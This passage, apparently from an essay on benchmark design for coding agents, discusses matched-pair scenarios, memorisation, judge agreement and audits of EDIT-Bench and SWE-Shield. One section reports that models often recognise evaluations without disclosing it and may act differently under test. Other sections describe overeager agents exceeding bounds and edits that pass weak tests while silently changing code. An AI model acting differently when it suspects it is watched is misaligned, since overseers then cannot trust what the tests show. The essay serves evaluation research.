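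Qu and colleagues also check every scenario before using it. They run a cautious, a moderate and an overeager scripted agent, and accept the scenario only if the cautious agent goes out of bounds less than the overeager one. For matched pairs, the tester could script one agent that always adds something, one that never does and one that knows the answer. The tester should keep a pair only if the first two agents each get one version right and the third gets both right.

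This check can miss subtler clues. For example, people who left something out on purpose might mention disks more often, and a model could learn to rely on that word. The tester can train a simple word-counting program on some of the notes and try it on differently worded ones, as Kwon did with matched messages. If the program scores much above 50%, the notes need rewriting.

### Projects that the model remembers

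If the documentation explaining why SQLite ignores accented letters was in a model's training data, the model could give the reason without using any evidence from the test. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a comparison in which models scored nearly 20 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than on tasks filtered by date to avoid overlap with training data.

Private scripts and recent projects reduce this risk. Pairs also help, because at least one version of a famous project's history must be invented, and a model that relies on memory will get that version wrong. The tester can also remove the note and ask about the artifact alone. If the model gives the project's real reason without evidence for it, it is probably relying on memory, and the tester can drop that pair.

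### Human judges who disagree

The fake `cp` can score a script, but people would have to judge whether an edited story still leaves its central event unsaid. Researchers often report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

```text
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

If two judges each call half the cases deliberate, they will agree on about 50% by chance. If they agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. Qu and colleagues report 0.73 for a second labelling of 50 runs. On a related measure for three judges, agreement among Zhu and colleagues' programmers was 0.69 on which repair was easier to review and 0.85 on which was more faithful to the original. Judges could well agree less about what an absent author wanted.

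Several people should read each version without knowing the intended answer. If most of them can't work out the author's reason, the context contains too little evidence, and the tester should either add more or move the case to the group where asking is best. The tester should also compare the model's d-prime with theirs, since a model that scores 1.03 is close to human performance if people score 1.2 but far below it if they score 3.

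### Models that suspect a test

*EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for whether models can tell that they are being tested, warns that a model that realises this may behave well because it is under evaluation, or badly because its actions have no real consequences. An agent that suspects a test of restraint might leave out retries that it would add in a real office.

A model may recognize a test without saying so, so checking whether it mentions its suspicion isn't enough. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank report, cites testing by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activations of any of the six models studied.

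A promising remedy is to start from a real coding session. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut such sessions partway through and had a language model continue them by playing the user and supplying the results of commands. A judge compared each transcript with real ones and picked the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time, about the same as for the untouched sessions (43%). It picked scenarios built from scratch 29% of the time. In 900 continuations, the tested models voiced uncertainty about whether the situation was real five times and never asserted that it was a test. Given the figures for Opus 4.6, the rarity of such remarks is weaker evidence of realism than the judge's comparisons.

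Matched pairs give some further protection, because suspicion that makes a model equally cautious in both versions will mostly change how often the model adds retries and have less effect on d-prime. This protection fails if the author's note itself looks planted, so the tester should put the note among dozens of ordinary entries.

### What existing benchmarks can contribute

For *EDIT-Bench*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected realistic requests through an extension for a popular code editor, along with each user's code, highlighted lines and cursor position. The requests, such as "do not use R style, use python style", are more informal and less precise than the instructions that annotators wrote for earlier benchmarks. Experienced programmers wrote tests to match what each user seemed to want, and a second programmer reviewed them.

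A test of design intent would need to include some of the problems that Chi and colleagues removed because they remained ambiguous even with all the context. Those problems would show whether a model asks for clarification. The test would also need more context about why the author left something out, since the context Chi and colleagues used reveals more about what the user wants. Showing models the highlighted lines raised success for five of seven leading models, by at most 3.5 points.

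The tests need to be stricter. In *Edit, But Verify*, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) audited EDIT-Bench and CanItEdit, the only two of more than 150 benchmarks they surveyed that met their criteria for instructed editing. Among the EDIT-Bench problems whose tests ran less than 75% of the edited lines, 59% had tests that would miss unwanted changes elsewhere in the file. One problem asks for dropout layers in a neural network, and its tests count those layers. A model could add them correctly, silently change the size of other parts of the network and still pass.

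Some tests also reject good work. In EDIT-Bench, 15 problems had not been solved by any of 40 models, and Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur traced 11 of those failures to the benchmark. One test requires 1² + 1² + 1² + 2² to equal 5, although the sum is 7. CanItEdit guards against such mistakes by checking that its tests fail on the original code and pass on a reference solution. A matched pair also needs a check that, for each version, the scoring program accepts that version's best edit and rejects the other version's.

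The audit's recommendations include testing whether an edit preserves existing behaviour, covering more programming languages and avoiding repeated code. Matched pairs need some repetition, because the two versions in a pair must share an artifact, but separate pairs should use different artifacts. Otherwise, a hundred variations on one backup script would look like broad evidence. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) has already paired whole projects, comparing agents on cleaner and messier versions of the same code.

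*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Shield, the closest existing benchmark to a test of design intent. It links 495 software problems to 1,787 design constraints that reviewers expressed in code reviews, and a language model checks whether each repair respects them. On the part drawn from SWE-bench Verified, agents passed the tests on 70% to 76% of problems, but fewer than half of the repairs that passed satisfied every applicable constraint. Passing the tests had almost no statistical association with respecting the design. Even when Yu and colleagues gave agents the relevant constraints, more than 30% of repairs violated at least one.

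SWE-Shield doesn't include a second version in which the same omission is an accident, so an agent could do well by always following the project's conventions. But its constraints could be adapted to create one. For example, one convention says that certain methods should pass errors to their caller instead of catching them, which is similar to what `set -e` does in the backup script. A tester could keep such a method and a request to make it more robust, then write a second review history in which the method's author admits forgetting the error handling.
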